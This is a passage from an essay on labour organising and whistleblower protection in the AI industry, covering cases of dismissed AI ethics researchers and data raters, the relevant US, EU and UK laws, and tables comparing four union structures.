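Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team in 2020 when managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models, including harm to marginalised groups, or take her name off it. She sent a list of conditions for staying. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, but Gebru has always said that the company fired her. Communications of the ACM reports that two engineers quit over her departure. Her colleague Margaret Mitchell publicly criticised the company, and in January 2021 Google locked her out of its network. Google's stated reason, quoted in Fortune (2021), was that an account had "exfiltrated thousands of files" and shared them outside the company. Google dismissed Mitchell a month later.

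The Alphabet Workers Union went public between the two cases, after a year of organising in secret, and its chair listed retaliation against AI ethics researchers among the things it would fight. But it had no contract with Google, so it could not take either case to arbitration, as a union whose contract banned unfair dismissal could have done.

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign a lifetime agreement not to criticise the company, and had told them they could lose equity they had already earned if they refused. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on the company's governance team, refused to sign and expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested equity and released former staff from the agreement. The following month, current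 and former staff of OpenAI and DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to stop enforcing such agreements and to let staff raise risks anonymously.

DeepMind's clause had remained in place through all this for more than two years, though the company employed some of the letter's signatories. Publicity about one employer evidently does little to change contracts at another. A craft union of engineers could compare contracts at every AI company and ask for the same change at all of them.

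### Raters who spoke out

Ed Stackhouse is the nearest equivalent to Liguori among the data workers. He had rated Google products for about ten years and earned $14.50 an hour from the vendor Appen. In May 2023 he wrote to a Senate committee that was holding a hearing on AI. According to Bloomberg, he warned in the letter that raters had to work so fast that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, could become a dangerous product. Appen fired him and five other raters the following month and soon reinstated them.

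The Alphabet Workers Union announced that the six also got back pay. That September Stackhouse drove from North Carolina to Washington to tell lawmakers, "don’t trust Google, trust Google workers" (the union's *Statement from Ed Stackhouse* (2023)). The union had also named Google as his employer, but that question was still unresolved in July 2025, when the docket of the NLRB's *Google LLC and Appen as Joint Employers* (2023) listed the case as open. By then Appen had lost the contract, which ended the job.

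Stackhouse's union helped him a good deal, but it relied on a law that protects American employees who act together over working conditions, whether or not they have a union. The same law protects employees much less if they complain only about the product. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians in Charlotte, North Carolina, who had handed out leaflets attacking the quality of their station's programmes without mentioning their pay dispute. Stackhouse had tied the danger to raters' working conditions, so he was better protected than a rater who only told a reporter that the chatbot gave bad medical advice.

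Ricardo Levario, the GlobalLogic rater who complained to the vendor's parent company, Hitachi, did less well and was dismissed. GlobalLogic said he had broken its policy on social channels, according to Outlook Business. The union's complaint, according to Fortune, alleges that the company wrote the policy because he had brought up pay on those channels, and that his dismissal made about 1,800 colleagues afraid to speak up. The Nation (2025) gave him and the others little chance at a labour board that the Trump administration had incapacitated. "Our power was never in the law," Rachael Sawyer, who still worked on the project, told the magazine.

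His case was about pay, like most documented cases, so there is little evidence of what happens to a rater who warns only about a model. One reason may be that raters normally warn by giving an answer a low score, which nobody gets fired for. People who go further face non-disclosure agreements, which AWU-CWA and TechEquity name as a barrier to organising. They also fear that the client will leave, as Meta did when it ended its contract with Sama weeks after annotators described the footage from Meta's glasses.

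The known cases are a skewed sample of both engineers and raters. An engineer whose manager quietly fixes a problem has no reason to call a journalist, so engineers' internal warnings may work more often than these cases suggest. Raters who said nothing because they had signed an agreement are also missing. Still, this skew does not easily explain why Liguori, Turner and Kokotajlo chose when to leave, while Stackhouse and Levario lost their jobs abruptly. Engineers can be pushed out too, as Gebru and Mitchell were, but both were well known and soon had new posts or organisations of their own.

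### Which workers the whistleblower laws cover

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American state law to protect whistleblowers at companies that train the largest AI models. It bars those companies from punishing "covered employees" for certain reports or using contracts to prevent such reports. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

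That definition leaves out nearly everyone in this account. Liguori would not have qualified in California because she worked on power grids, and Stackhouse would not have qualified because a vendor employed him. A worker's report must also concern either a breach of the law itself or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. A false claim about ginkgo falls far below that threshold. The report must go to a public authority or to someone suitable inside the company, so the law does not protect a person who goes straight to the press.

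Legislators chose to exclude vendors' staff. SB 1047, the more ambitious California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have counted contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers as employees if they worked on the risk of critical harm. Raters would still have had to show that their work met that condition, but red-teamers hired through a vendor probably could have done so.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, is broader. As introduced, it would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, including the expert raters whom American labour law leaves out. It would protect them if they reported a violation of federal law or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and no contract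 could waive the protection. The bill would apply to a vendor that sacked a rater, but it is less clear whether it would stop Google from asking the vendor to send somebody else.

European law deals with that last problem more directly than any of the American texts. The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects employees, the self-employed and anyone working under the supervision of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. It forbids reprisals including blacklisting and the early cancellation of a contract for services, and its protection can extend to the firm the whistleblower works for. If a moderator at a vendor in Barcelona reports that a client is breaking the EU's AI Act, and the client cancels the vendor's contract because of the report, the cancellation is retaliation under the directive's text. The client's reason would be hard to prove, but once the moderator has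 shown that the harm followed the report, the client has to justify the cancellation.

The AI Act extends the EU Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act from August 2026. The Act does not regulate AI used exclusively for military purposes, so an engineer in Paris who objected to a weapons contract would have to rely on another law. A Kenyan annotator working for a European client may be covered by the directive's wording but would have trouble getting a European court to undo a dismissal in Nairobi.

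| Text | Engineer employed by the AI company | Rater employed by a vendor | What the report must be about |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Only if the job is to deal with critical safety risks | No | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of the Act |
| United States, AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Yes | Yes, and independent contractors too | Breaches of federal law, or substantial and specific danger |
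| EU, whistleblower directive with the AI Act | Yes | Yes | Breaches of the AI Act or other listed EU law |
| Britain, Employment Rights Act 1996 | Yes | Often, if the vendor supplies the worker to the client | Crime, breach of a legal duty, or danger to health, safety or the environment, among others |

Liguori's case fell under the British law, which voids any contract term that would stop a worker from making a protected report. DeepMind's clause therefore could not lawfully have blocked a warning that met the law's test for protection. But the test is stricter for reports to the press, and a moral objection to a lawful contract might fail it. Most of what Liguori said was opinion about the company, which a non-disparagement clause can still restrict and a whistleblower law usually doesn't protect.

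All these laws also offer compensation or reinstatement only after someone has lost a job, and often after years of litigation. A union can do things the laws cannot, such as sending a representative to the first disciplinary meeting or threatening a strike.

### Four ways to organise, on five tests

AI workers could organise in at least four ways: a craft union for engineers, a separate union for data workers, one union for everyone, or an alliance of separate unions with a written agreement to support each other. The entries below are judgements based on the cases and laws in this and earlier sections, and they assume that each union has won recognition somewhere.

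| Test | Engineers' craft union | Data workers' union | One union for all | Separate unions in an alliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to evidence of danger | Test logs and release decisions, but few individual answers | Individual answers and rating instructions, but no logs | Both, if secrecy agreements let members share | Both, on the same condition |
| Protection from dismissal | Good for engineers | Weak, because the client can drop the vendor | Good for engineers, uncertain for raters | Good for engineers, and for raters if the engineers bargain for it |
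| Freedom to speak | Good, since companies fear losing engineers | Poor | Better for raters, whose engineer colleagues can speak for them | Similar, if the engineers' union is willing |
| Power to refuse work | Real, but the company can reassign tasks | Small | Larger if both groups refuse together | Larger, within the limits on sympathy action |
| Cost of replacing a striker | High, though AI agents are lowering it | Low for routine rating, higher for experts | High only if engineers strike | High only if engineers strike, and their own dispute must justify it |

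The alliance seems the best of the four for someone who reports a danger, though not by much. It is the only one that could give raters some of the engineers' bargaining power without requiring them to share an employer or vote together on pay.

The case for an engineers' craft union is better than its reputation suggests. Fortune (2026) reported that when Google signed the Pentagon deal, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to similar contracts, and only Anthropic had refused. DeepMind's staff want a right to refuse such projects, but that right would do little to stop the military from getting the same service from another company. Craft unions exist to organize across employers, so one with members at every AI company could ask for the right everywhere at once. A union confined to one company's staff could not do this, however inclusive it was.

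An American union would have to use that reach carefully. In 1980 the dockworkers' union refused to handle Soviet cargo in protest at the invasion of Afghanistan, and two years later the Supreme Court held that this was an illegal secondary boycott. Engineers who refused their own employer's project would be in a different position from dockers who hurt a neutral importer, but a right of refusal written into each contract would be safer than a coordinated boycott. The larger objection is that engineers miss a lot. Liguori, a DeepMind engineer, learned about Nimbus much as everybody else did. An engineers' union would be even less likely to know that a vendor was telling its raters to guess.

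Those raters have good reason to form a union of their own. It could bargain for enough time to check an answer and for the right to skip subjects they do not understand, which would prevent some bad ratings instead of reporting them afterwards. The raters would also be free of a conflict of interest that engineers have, because an engineer paid in stock does better when the model ships on time. But the vendor often does not set these rules. Google changed the instructions on skipping, so even a perfect contract with GlobalLogic might not have changed them back. A client that dislikes the union can also buy ratings elsewhere, so the raters' union would have less power than an engineers' union to get its complaints heard.

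A single union for engineers and raters could combine their evidence. Suppose a rater notices that a model keeps recommending ginkgo to people with tardive dyskinesia. The rater tells a union steward, who asks an engineer in the same union to check whether the pattern appears across thousands of conversations. If it does, the engineer can raise it inside the company without naming the rater. The engineer would not have known where to look without the rater's report, and the rater alone could not have shown that the problem went beyond one bad answer.

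However, both might be breaking a non-disclosure agreement unless the union had first won permission to share such reports. The Alphabet Workers Union has included both engineers and raters since 2021, and its best-known successes for raters concern pay and jobs. In 2025 Google settled a complaint from the union and affirmed that all its employees could talk about the government's antitrust case against the company, which an executive had told them not to discuss (Search Engine World's *Google Reverses Course and Ends Employee Gag Order*). The settlement covered Google's own employees. Engineers who feared being outvoted by raters would also stay out of a joint union, which would then lack their bargaining power.

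An alliance between the engineers' and raters' unions would avoid the vote. The engineers' union could ask the AI company to add a clause to its vendor contracts that forbids anyone to remove a worker from a project for reporting a fault. Airlines can do the same for their contractors' staff. The raters' union would collect the reports, and the engineers' union would make sure someone answered them.

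The weak point of an alliance is that the raters would have no vote in the engineers' union, which would do the bargaining. If the company offered the engineers a better stock plan in exchange for dropping the vendor clause, the raters could only object. The engineers could not easily strike for them either, since Britain forbids sympathy strikes against another employer and the American ban on secondary boycotts would usually apply. In the meat strike of 1904, the separate unions agreed to help, but permission came too late. An alliance would need to settle in advance what each union must do when a member of the other is dismissed for a warning. It would also need to put the vendor clause among the engineers' first demands, before the company offers anything in exchange for dropping it.
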